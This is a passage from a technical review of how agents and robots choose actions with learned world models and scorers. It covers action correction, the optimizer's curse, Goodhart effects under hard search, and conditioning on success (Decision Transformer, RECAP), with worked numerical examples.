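Ranking can't help when every proposal is bad, which Biré and colleagues found was common on the flight-booking task they examined. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the agent reject all its proposals. A language model with no special training as a world model describes the likely result of each action. A judge then scores each result 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial completion or 1 for success. If no action scores high enough, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions, up to a fixed number of rounds.

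The improvements were small. On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, the success rate was 24.5%, compared with 22.7% for both an agent that acted directly and WebDreamer's method of simulating and ranking proposals. On 300 tasks on live websites, the rate was 16.0%, compared with 12.7% for the direct agent and 14.7% for WebDreamer's method. The lead over WebDreamer's method is about four tasks in each case, well within chance. In a smaller test of 56 tasks, starting with a single proposal and revising it worked as well as starting with several. If that holds on larger tests, revision could replace some of the sampling.

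Li and colleagues' larger gain might come from training the world model, or from differences in the agents and websites used in the two experiments. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate simulations can lead to poor revisions.

### Explanations written with hindsight

Sun and colleagues judge the action directly, without first predicting the next observation. Their model labels an action *critical* if it makes necessary progress, *exploratory* if it usefully reduces uncertainty, and *noisy* if it does neither. The model also writes a reason for each label and, for noisy actions, a replacement action with new reasoning.

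To make the training data, another language model labelled each action in complete successful runs, with access to what happened afterwards. Using hindsight is legitimate for the label, because the label is what the model must learn to predict, but it causes leakage in the explanation. For example, the labelling model might write, "This search is wasted because the answer is on another site," using information the agent did not have at the time. A model trained on such explanations learns to state guesses as facts.

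Sun and colleagues therefore rejected explanations that relied on information unavailable before the action. They also took three annotations of each decision and favoured those that agreed. But the same language model wrote and checked the annotations, so it may have missed some of its own leaks. Their main ablations vary the intervention and the stages of training but not this filter, so it is unclear how much the filter helps.

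The resulting judge achieved a macro-F1 score of 70.5% on 3,000 held-out decisions, against 59.9% for the best general-purpose model. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three labels equally. Replacing the noisy actions of a 35-billion-parameter agent raised its average score on six search, terminal and coding benchmarks from 42.2 to 48.8. On three of these benchmarks, replacing randomly chosen actions at the same rate gave about a third of the gain, so most of the benefit depended on choosing which actions to replace. The labels still aren't success probabilities, partly because all the annotated runs had succeeded.

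### Action rules with a guarantee

A world model can also consist of explicit rules. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) describes a state as a list of statements that are each true or false, such as "the cup is full". Its algorithm, SAM+, learns a model of each action from a log.

- *When the agent may take it.* The algorithm requires every fact that held each time the action appears in the log. If every logged pour happened with the light on, the rule requires the light to be on, until a run shows otherwise.
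- *What it changes.* If the agent took the action n times while a fact was false, and the fact became true k times, the probability of that change lies in the interval

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

To make all the intervals hold at once with probability 1 − δ, Juba and Stern set δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|), where |F| is the number of facts and |A| the number of actions. Changes that always or never happened in the log have narrower intervals.

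Suppose a robot poured 200 times into an empty cup and filled it 180 times. With 20 facts, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.74 to 1. For a plan that needs three successful pours, the estimated success probability is 0.9³ = 0.73, but the guaranteed probability is 0.74³ = 0.41. The planner searches for the policy with the highest guaranteed probability.

The first guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value and every action the rules allow is possible in reality. This covers all plans at once, so the guaranteed figure holds for whichever plan the planner selects. Juba and Stern call such a model "safe", meaning that its bounds are correct, not that its actions are harmless.

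The second guarantee concerns how well the planner will do. If the logged policies reached their goals with probability p, then with enough runs the planner's policy reaches the goals of new problems with probability at least p − ε. This holds with probability 1 − 2δ over the log. The sufficient number of runs is

$$m \ge \frac{4096\,|A|^2|F|^3L^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^4\varepsilon^4}\,\ln\frac{4|F||A|}{\delta},$$

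where L is the average length of a run. For the robot above, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁶ runs. The bound shows that the requirement grows only polynomially, but it is no guide to how much data to collect. The first guarantee is more useful in practice because it applies to a log of any size.

Juba and Stern also give a version for ordinary planners, which need single probabilities instead of intervals. This version forbids actions whose intervals are too wide and uses the interval midpoints for the rest. The guarantee weakens to p − 3ε.

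Both versions assume that the agent observes every fact and that only its own actions change those facts. New problems must come from the same distribution as the logged ones, although their goals can differ. Both versions also assume that an action's effects are independent of each other, which is often false. When a robot lifts a cup, "holding the cup" becomes true and "the cup is on the table" becomes false at the same time. If lifting works 90% of the time, independent rules assign both changes together a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.9, and assign 0.18 to impossible states in which only one has happened. Juba and Stern suggest treating small groups of linked facts as one variable, but someone still has to define the facts, and screenshots and code repositories don't come with a list of them.

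## Picking the action with the highest predicted success

Once a model can score actions, an agent can take the one with the highest score. Methods differ in where the candidate actions come from and how strongly the scores influence the choice. All of them tend to favour actions that the model overrates, and searching through more candidates can make the agent perform worse.

### Four search procedures

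When there are only a few options, such as the legal moves in a puzzle, the agent can score them all and take the best. A robot can move in infinitely many ways, so it needs another way to choose which movements to score.

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N proposed actions from a policy that already works fairly well and takes the one with the highest score. Best-of-Q does this with three proposals for a web page. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), each proposal is a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the chosen sequence, looks again and repeats the process. The proposals have to differ. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) warns that a policy trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, so that N proposals are no better than one. Stopping its training early keeps some variety but may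 leave a weaker policy.

The *cross-entropy method*, which V-JEPA 2-AC's planner uses, can find plans that weren't in the first set of proposals. In each round, it samples plans from a bell curve and fits a new curve to the best few. The centre of the final curve can serve as the plan.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a planner that drew 300 plans, kept 10, and repeated this 30 times, so it made 9,000 evaluations for each plan it carried out.

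*Path-integral control*, usually called MPPI, averages plans instead of picking one. It samples N plans around a starting plan and gives plan i, with score Ĵᵢ, the weight

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}}.$$

The agent carries out the first action of the weighted average and then plans again. The *temperature* λ controls how strongly the weights favor higher-scoring plans. If three plans score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their weights are 30%, 33% and 37% at λ = 1, but 9%, 24% and 67% at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches 0, the best plan gets all the weight, as in best-of-N. Averaging can fail even when the plans are good. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it.

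### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose 16 actions each succeed half the time, and a model predicts their success probabilities with independent Gaussian errors of mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, so the highest prediction averages about 0.68, even though the true probability is 0.50. With 256 such actions, the highest prediction averages about 0.78.

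This is the *optimizer's curse*. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the name to Smith and Winkler (2006) and the idea to earlier work on management decisions and auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a short proof of an upper limit. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates, and for errors with Gaussian-like tails of scale s, the largest averages at most

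$$s\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

For the example, this limit is 0.24 with 16 actions and 0.33 with 256.

If the actions' true success probabilities differ, choosing the highest score still helps, but the gain is smaller than the gap in scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives that, under Gaussian assumptions, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose the true success probabilities also have a standard deviation of 0.10, so this share is one half. The winner of 16 then scores 0.75 on average but succeeds about 62% of the time.

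A threshold creates the same bias even when there is only one candidate action. If an agent acts only when the score exceeds 0.60, an action with a true probability of 0.50 and the same error passes 16% of the time, with an average score of 0.65 when it does.

An error affects the choice only if it varies between candidates. If poor lighting makes a model score every candidate 0.2 too high, the order stays the same and the agent takes the same action. A scorer can therefore be good at distinguishing easy situations from hard ones and still be useless for choosing an action. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) concludes that the model it studied needed a scorer trained to compare alternative actions from the same state, rather than to estimate how good each state is.

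### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the examples so far, a higher-scoring action is always at least as likely to succeed as a lower-scoring one, so adding candidates can't lower the true success rate. It can if the model badly overrates certain kinds of action. Suppose 99% of a policy's proposals succeed half the time and score near 0.5, while 1% are unfamiliar movements that succeed 10% of the time but score 0.95. With 16 candidates, the agent picks an unfamiliar movement 15% of the time, and its success rate is 44%. With 256 candidates, it picks one 92% of the time, and its success rate is 13%.

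Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N with a flawed scorer on 60 simulated robot tasks with safety constraints. The scorer simulated each proposal and rated its progress and safety. The team deliberately introduced errors, such as 10 cm of noise in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too strongly.

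On average, going from one candidate to 75 still raised the share of runs that completed the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free scorer. But in some groups of tasks, the gains disappeared with more search. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion on one group fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so the groups don't show how often gains disappear.

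They also found a limit to filtering. For the scorer with noisy positions, they kept only the candidates it rated safe and chose the one with the most predicted progress. Among the saved decisions, the number of choices that actually broke a constraint rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The filter couldn't catch these because the scorer had rated them safe.

### Goodhart in the Planner

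Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how well a learned scorer remains reliable as a planner searches harder for actions that it scores highly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

Their scorer learned from preferences, not success labels. Each training example was a pair of clips, with a label for which clip showed better behaviour. The scorer assigns a reward to each step, and training fits

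$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)\big),$$

where R̂ is a clip's total predicted reward and σ is the sigmoid. These rewards have no natural zero or scale, so they can't be read as success probabilities. But the planner uses them just as it would use an outcome model's scores.

In the main experiments, the tasks and labels were as follows.

- *Walking robots.* For two simulated robots, Cheetah and Hopper, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips each. Their choices agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs.
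- *Robot arm.* For opening a drawer and sliding a plate, a program labelled up to 2,000 pairs, with deliberate mistakes. It agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs.
- *Human labels for the arm.* The researchers also labelled some of these pairs themselves without knowing the true ranking. On the first 300 drawer pairs, they agreed with it on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide.

The planner, MPPI, sampled 256 plans of 20 steps each around the plan of a policy cloned from logged behaviour. It used the true simulator to predict motion, so any failure that didn't occur with a perfect scorer had to come from the learned scorer. The table gives the average true reward per run, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Gentle search means λ = 3 and hard search means λ = 0.01. The arm's scorers learned from either 500 synthetic labels or 300 labels from one person.

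| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

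With the human labels, hard search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it every time. In a recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it. On Hopper, even the perfect scorer did worse than the cloned policy, because the robot often fell over after the end of the planner's 20-step horizon. But search helped on a third arm task, opening a window, regardless of how many labels the scorer had.

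#### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Researchers usually test the scorer on labelled pairs left out of training. The scorers got between 75% and 97% of these right, and the one that never opened the drawer got 97%.

A planner has to compare plans that differ only slightly, but the labelled pairs came from runs with widely varying amounts of noise. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards.

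The human labels also lacked a preference for 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, which the labeller had marked as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order but left out those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. When they left out 55 random pairs instead, it again succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The close pairs seem to contain the information that the planner needed most.

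Success labels avoid ties, but close comparisons still need many runs. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 65%, each needs about 750 runs for the difference to reach two standard errors. An outcome model could therefore have the same weakness, though this experiment doesn't test one.

#### How much search a scorer can support

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on the harm from errors. Let wᵢ be a plan's weight relative to an equal share, so that wᵢ = 1 for every plan when there is no search. The strength of the search is

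$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals. Then, compared with picking a proposal at random,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\, s.$$

Suppose a model gives 256 plans success scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The top plan scores about 0.28 above average. For a single plan out of 256, s is about 16, so the guaranteed gain is 0.28 − 0.05 × 16 = −0.52, which means the top plan could be worse than average. Picking at random from the best 64 plans has a smaller predicted gain, 0.13, but s is only 1.7, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.04. These are worst cases, and the top plan may well be better in practice.

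If σₑ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain. If it is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weights that rise linearly with the score above a cut-off m:

$$w_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - m}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ set so that } \lambda s = \sigma_e.$$

To estimate σₑ, an evaluator ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer agrees with the evaluator on a fraction c of them, its correlation with the truth is approximately

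$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big),$$

and σₑ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ̂²). At 50% agreement or less, the planner doesn't search. At 75%, the correlation is 0.71.

With this rule, the arm succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three settings from the table. Its reward was 840 and 852 in the two drawer settings and 959 in the plate setting, or 86–95% of what the cloned policy got alone. The rule prevented the damage on these tasks, but the robot would have done better without a planner. With the human-label scorer, every calibration turned the planner's search off. The rule beat the cloned policy only on Hopper, with 539 against 502.

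The evaluator in these tests was the true reward, which a deployed robot doesn't have. If another evaluator shares a mistake with the scorer, comparing their rankings won't detect it. When the person who had labelled the scorer's training data ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 when the other researcher ranked the pairs, and also with the first person's rankings after a correction for pairs marked as ties.

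### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can also fail because its candidates include no good action. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) recommends checking separately whether any candidate would have succeeded and whether the scorer would have picked it. Jia and colleagues applied a related test to planners that, like V-JEPA 2-AC's, search for a plan whose predicted result is close to a goal image.

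For each failed task, Jia and colleagues scored a known solution with the planner's own model. If the solution scored better than every recorded candidate, they called the failure a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had tried it. Otherwise, they called it a *scoring failure*. The table gives results for two world models on PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and on short Metaworld tasks, where a robot arm moves objects.

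| Task and model | Failures | Search failures | Successes | Successes with four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 | 62 | 70 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 | 27 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted results on 108 of 112 tasks, but those plans didn't reliably come closer to the goal. The rise from 27 to 34 could be due to chance. Distance to the goal image separated successes from failures almost perfectly when measured from the images the plans really produced (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the distance measure was not the problem. It scored 0.54 when applied to the predicted images.

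In another test, the candidates were 30 sequences of actions from recorded demonstrations. For 95% of new Metaworld tasks, at least one of the 30 would have worked, but DINO-WM picked a working one for only 50% of tasks, compared with 45% for a random choice.

The cause of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues kept the PushT task the same but stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision, most failures became scoring failures. The test requires a known solution for each task, so it is useful in development but not in deployment. Using it to choose between remedies also worked no better than comparing their success rates.

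A planner that predicts more reward than it receives isn't necessarily exploiting its model. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, compared planners that steered a simulated robot around hazards using world models learned from logs. All of them predicted about 2 points more reward than they received. At the shortest planning horizon, the average excess ranged from 2.05 to 2.19, even though some planners sampled plans and others refined them using the model's gradients. Younger attributes the optimism to a value estimate fitted to the better logged actions, and found no evidence that refining a sampled plan exploited the model more than sampling alone. But every planner optimised against the model, so some or all of them may still have exploited it.

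### Remedies and their measured effects

Conservative Q-learning trains a model to give cautious scores. Other remedies change only how the agent uses the scores. Bakshi and Bose tested several of these under hard search. The table repeats the standard planner's results for comparison.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
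| Five scorers, mean minus one standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Five scorers, mean with linear weights | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

*Ensembles* penalise plans when their scorers disagree. This worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels, where the arm had been moving into an unfamiliar corner that single scorers overrated. It helped little in the other arm settings. Scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

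*Staying near the logging policy* limits how many errors the search can find. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a planner considers only a restricted set of policies, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\text{loss from the restriction} + 2 \times \text{largest error on any policy in the set}.$$

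A smaller set increases the first term and reduces the second. In randomly generated problems, a moderate restriction worked best, and more data reduced the need for restriction.

In an extreme version on Metaworld, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 demonstrated action sequences whose start and end best matched the task, and executed the average without using the world model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, against at most 87 when they used a model to choose among the same 30. But the matching used the goal position of the robot's hand, and without that information averaging solved only 13. On PushT, which requires precise movements, averaging did much worse than a model-based search that started from the demonstrations.

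A milder option is to choose randomly among candidates, favoring those with higher scores. Khattar and colleagues found that this raised safe completion by 1 to 4 percentage points over taking the top score. But they tried four strengths for each type of error, and these gains are among the best results, so the optimizer's curse applies to these estimates too. The largest gain is only about 1.5 standard errors.

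*Labelling the planner's own choices* helped most on the drawer. Bakshi and Bose replaced half of the 500 synthetic labels with labels on clips from the planner's own runs. Hard search then earned 834 instead of 504. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it earned 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs. That beat the cloned policy's 898 and matched a scorer trained on 2,000 labels from the original log. The drawback is that someone has to run the planner while its scorer is still unreliable.

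Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, used this kind of feedback on a larger scale. In simulated homes, a robot had to pick up household objects, and its original policy succeeded about 30% of the time. They left the policy unchanged and trained a scorer to choose among 32 proposals. Over ten rounds, they collected 20 new runs per task and trained the scorer on them. The scorer used the lowest estimate from an ensemble. When training covered several tasks, this method beat fine-tuning the policy on its own successes by 15 to 21 percentage points. With enough variety in the training tasks, it also improved on the original policy for objects not used in training. The method combined new runs with cautious estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

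## Choosing actions by conditioning on success

An agent can also use outcome labels without scoring any actions while it runs. The engineer trains a policy to produce the actions that appear in successful runs. In the simplest version, the engineer discards the failed runs and trains the policy to imitate the rest. Another version trains on every run and gives the policy the run's outcome label as an extra input. In deployment, the engineer always sets this label to "success".

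Both versions estimate the probability of each action given the history and eventual success. Unlike best-of-N, neither needs a scorer or several proposals at each step.

### What conditioning does to the logging policy

Write π_log(a|h) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in history h. Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a \mid h, \text{success}) = \pi_{\log}(a \mid h)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid h)} = \pi_{\log}(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

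Conditioning on success therefore makes an action more common if its success probability is above average and less common if it is below. Q and V are both defined under the logging policy. The ratio of Q to V measures the action's effect only if no hidden cause influenced both the action and the outcome.

Suppose the logging policy uses two actions equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. The logging policy's success rate V is then 0.75, so the conditioned policy takes the better action with probability 0.5 × 0.9/0.75 = 0.6. The conditioned policy's success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, up from 0.75. Always choosing the better action would give 0.9.

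For a single decision, the gain equals the variance of Q across the logged choices divided by V, which is 0.0225/0.75 = 0.03 here. The gain can't be negative, but it is small when the actions in the log are about equally good. Rare actions also stay rare: if the logging policy takes the 90% action only 1% of the time, conditioning raises that to 1.5%. The advantage is that a well-fitted policy seldom produces the unfamiliar, overrated actions that a planner tends to find.

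Repeating the procedure on new runs helps more. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so after six rounds the policy takes that action 92% of the time and succeeds in 88% of runs. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that repeating it leads to the best policy if there is only one goal and every update is exact.

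### Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer

In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a network takes the desired result and predicts the action, the reverse of an outcome model. In *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), Paster, McIlraith and Ba credit the idea to him and to Kumar, Peng and Levine, who published a similar method in 2019.

The best-known version is the *Decision Transformer*, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the previous states and actions and a target for the total reward still to be collected. During training, the target is the reward that the logged run went on to collect, while in deployment the user chooses it. The model learned from fixed logs and performed about as well as methods that estimate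 values. According to Paster and colleagues, later work found that a much smaller network with two layers did as well or better on most tasks.

The method is popular because it turns reinforcement learning into supervised prediction. It uses neither bootstrapped targets nor a maximum over actions, so it avoids the errors that build up in Q-learning.

### Runs that succeeded by luck

Conditioning treats the actions in a successful run as examples of how to succeed, even if the run succeeded by luck. Paster and colleagues use a three-action gambling game to illustrate this. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble is equally likely to pay 1 or lose 6, so it loses 2.5 on average. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. The logging policy chooses each action a third of the time.

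A policy that aims for a reward of 1 learns from the runs that earned 1. Two-thirds of these runs took the safe action, and a third took the first gamble and won. The policy copies these proportions and earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) = -0.17$$

on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

Part of the problem comes from conditioning on money instead of a success label. If success means earning 1, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 83%, as Bayes' rule predicts. But the label doesn't record the size of the losses, and the policy still gambles a third of the time.

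Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the policy can reliably hit a target only if knowing that a run hit it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Every target in a deterministic environment meets this condition. Most of the usual tests were deterministic or nearly so, which may be why the problem went unnoticed.

They also tested the method on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games at its best setting, compared with 70% for conservative Q-learning. Training it on all 5 million logged steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve its performance.

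### Imitating successes at other goals

Hindsight relabelling creates a different problem when one policy is used for several goals. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training such a policy on relabelled successes can make it worse than the policy that produced the log. Their proof splits the training into two steps. The first averages the actions taken in a state over all the goals the agent was pursuing, and the second reweights that average by Q/V for each goal. The reweighting helps, but the averaging discards the logged policy's information about which action suits which goal.

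In an invented example, a robot is asked to put a cup on the left shelf half the time and on the right shelf half the time. A left push puts the cup on the left shelf 60% of the time and on the right shelf 40% of the time. A right push does the reverse. The existing policy pushes towards the requested shelf 90% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of runs.

The engineer relabels every run with the shelf the cup reached. Across both goals, the log contains equal numbers of left and right pushes. Of the runs that ended on the left shelf, 60% used a left push, so the new policy pushes left 60% of the time when asked for the left shelf. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. More runs or a larger network wouldn't change this, and another round of relabeling and training gives 52% again. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which the trained policies get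 about 13% less reward than the original ones, and they prove that in some problems performance falls with every round.

The averaging is most harmful when different goals require different actions in the same state. It does no harm if the goals take the agent through different states, and it can reduce noise if they require similar actions.

Eysenbach and colleagues correct for it by training a second policy that ignores the goal, π_N, and using it to recover the ratio Q/V. They then apply that ratio to the old policy for the goal, β:

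$$\tilde\pi(a \mid h, g) \propto \beta(a \mid h, g)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid h)}$$

In the shelf example, the correction raises the probability of the right choice from 90% to 93%, and the probability of success from 58% to 58.6%. On five standard goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. When the researchers skewed the distribution of actions in those tasks, the median improvement was 149%, and when they skewed the distribution of goals, it was 62%. Plain relabelling may therefore work well on benchmarks with balanced data but badly on uneven logs from real use.

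### Conditioning on an estimated advantage

The engineer can remove the effect of luck by labeling actions according to how well they work on average. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, does this for whole runs. It learns to group runs by what the agent did, so that a run's group carries no information about chance events in the environment. It then labels each run with its group's average return, so a winning gamble gets the same label as a losing one. ESPER always took the safe action in the gambling game and won 81% of games of 2048.

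The label can also be a "yes" or "no" for each action, depending on whether its estimated advantage is above some threshold. In the example with success rates of 90% and 60%, the advantages are +0.15 and −0.15, so with a threshold of zero, only the better action gets a "yes". A policy conditioned on "yes" always takes that action and succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 78% for a policy conditioned on success.

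This works only if the advantage estimate averages over many outcomes. If the engineer estimates it as one run's outcome minus V, every success gives 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and every failure gives −0.75, whichever action the agent took. The "yes" label then marks exactly the successful runs, so the policy returns to 78%.

### RECAP: advantages as a text input

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used advantage labels in *π\*0.6* to improve a large robot policy made by the company Physical Intelligence. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter network that generates the movements. The training method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

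#### The value function

A separate, smaller model estimates the value of each situation from the images and the instruction. It is fitted directly to complete runs and predicts the total remaining reward, not the probability of success. Each step gives a reward of −1, success adds nothing, and failure adds a large penalty. For a run that succeeds, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

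This measure rewards speed as well as success. Suppose the failure penalty is 10,000 steps. An action that saves 500 steps then has a positive advantage even if it raises the chance of failure by 4 percentage points, because the extra risk adds only 400 steps to the expected penalty. With a larger penalty, the robot would accept less risk to finish sooner.

#### From values to a policy

RECAP starts with pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuning on demonstrations of the target task. After that, it runs in rounds of five steps each.

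1. Robots attempt the task with the current policy, and people label each run as a success or failure. In some runs, an operator takes control to correct mistakes.
2. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. For each step, the method compares the estimated value with the value 50 steps later. In units of steps, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = -50 + \hat V(o_{t+50}) - \hat V(o_t),$$

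where o_t is the observation at step t. If the estimated time to completion falls from 3,000 steps to 2,900 during those 50 steps, the advantage is +50.

4. Actions above a threshold get the text input "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the steps in new runs were positive.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, to reproduce each action given its label. In deployment, the label is always "positive".

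The estimate in step 3, like a temporal-difference target, depends less on chance than a run's final outcome does, but chance events during the 50 steps, such as a cup slipping, still affect it. During pretraining, Amin and colleagues instead used the return of the whole run, which they acknowledge has higher variance.

They also removed the label from 30% of training examples, so that the policy learned to act both with and without it. Comparing its two predictions allows a stronger preference for positive actions:

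$$\hat\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid h, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid h)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary conditioned policy. Higher values exaggerate the difference, but very high values can make the robot move too aggressively. The researchers relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate values of β, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where those values helped.

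#### Human corrections

Corrections always get the label "positive", whatever the value function estimates. This assumes that the operator always chooses good actions. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, but note that taking over disrupts a run and that even experts vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot actions it would not have tried. Speed improvements have to come from the robot's own runs.

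#### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

The table compares the final policy with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, before it learned from its own runs. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task and time limit | New runs | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | Up about 50% | Above 90%, from a high start |
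| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso, 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Assemble a cardboard box, 600 s | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | About doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

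Much of the throughput gain probably came from speed. Halving a 20% failure rate, for example, raises successes per attempt by only an eighth. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round, then rose in the second. The robots also worked for long periods, including 13 hours making espresso.

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the advantage labels help, because that task used no corrections. On the same task and data, Amin and colleagues tried two other ways of using the value function. One imitated actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantage. It succeeded fairly often but was much slower than RECAP. The other, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, also had much lower throughput than RECAP. They didn't test a policy conditioned on the run's final outcome, so the results don't show how much the estimated advantages add to plain conditioning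 on success.

RECAP also removed a specific mistake. From one starting position, the earlier policy often left a T-shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, the robot folded the shirt correctly from that position 97% of the time. The paper's main text says this training needed no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the experiment.

### A comparison on up to 96 robots

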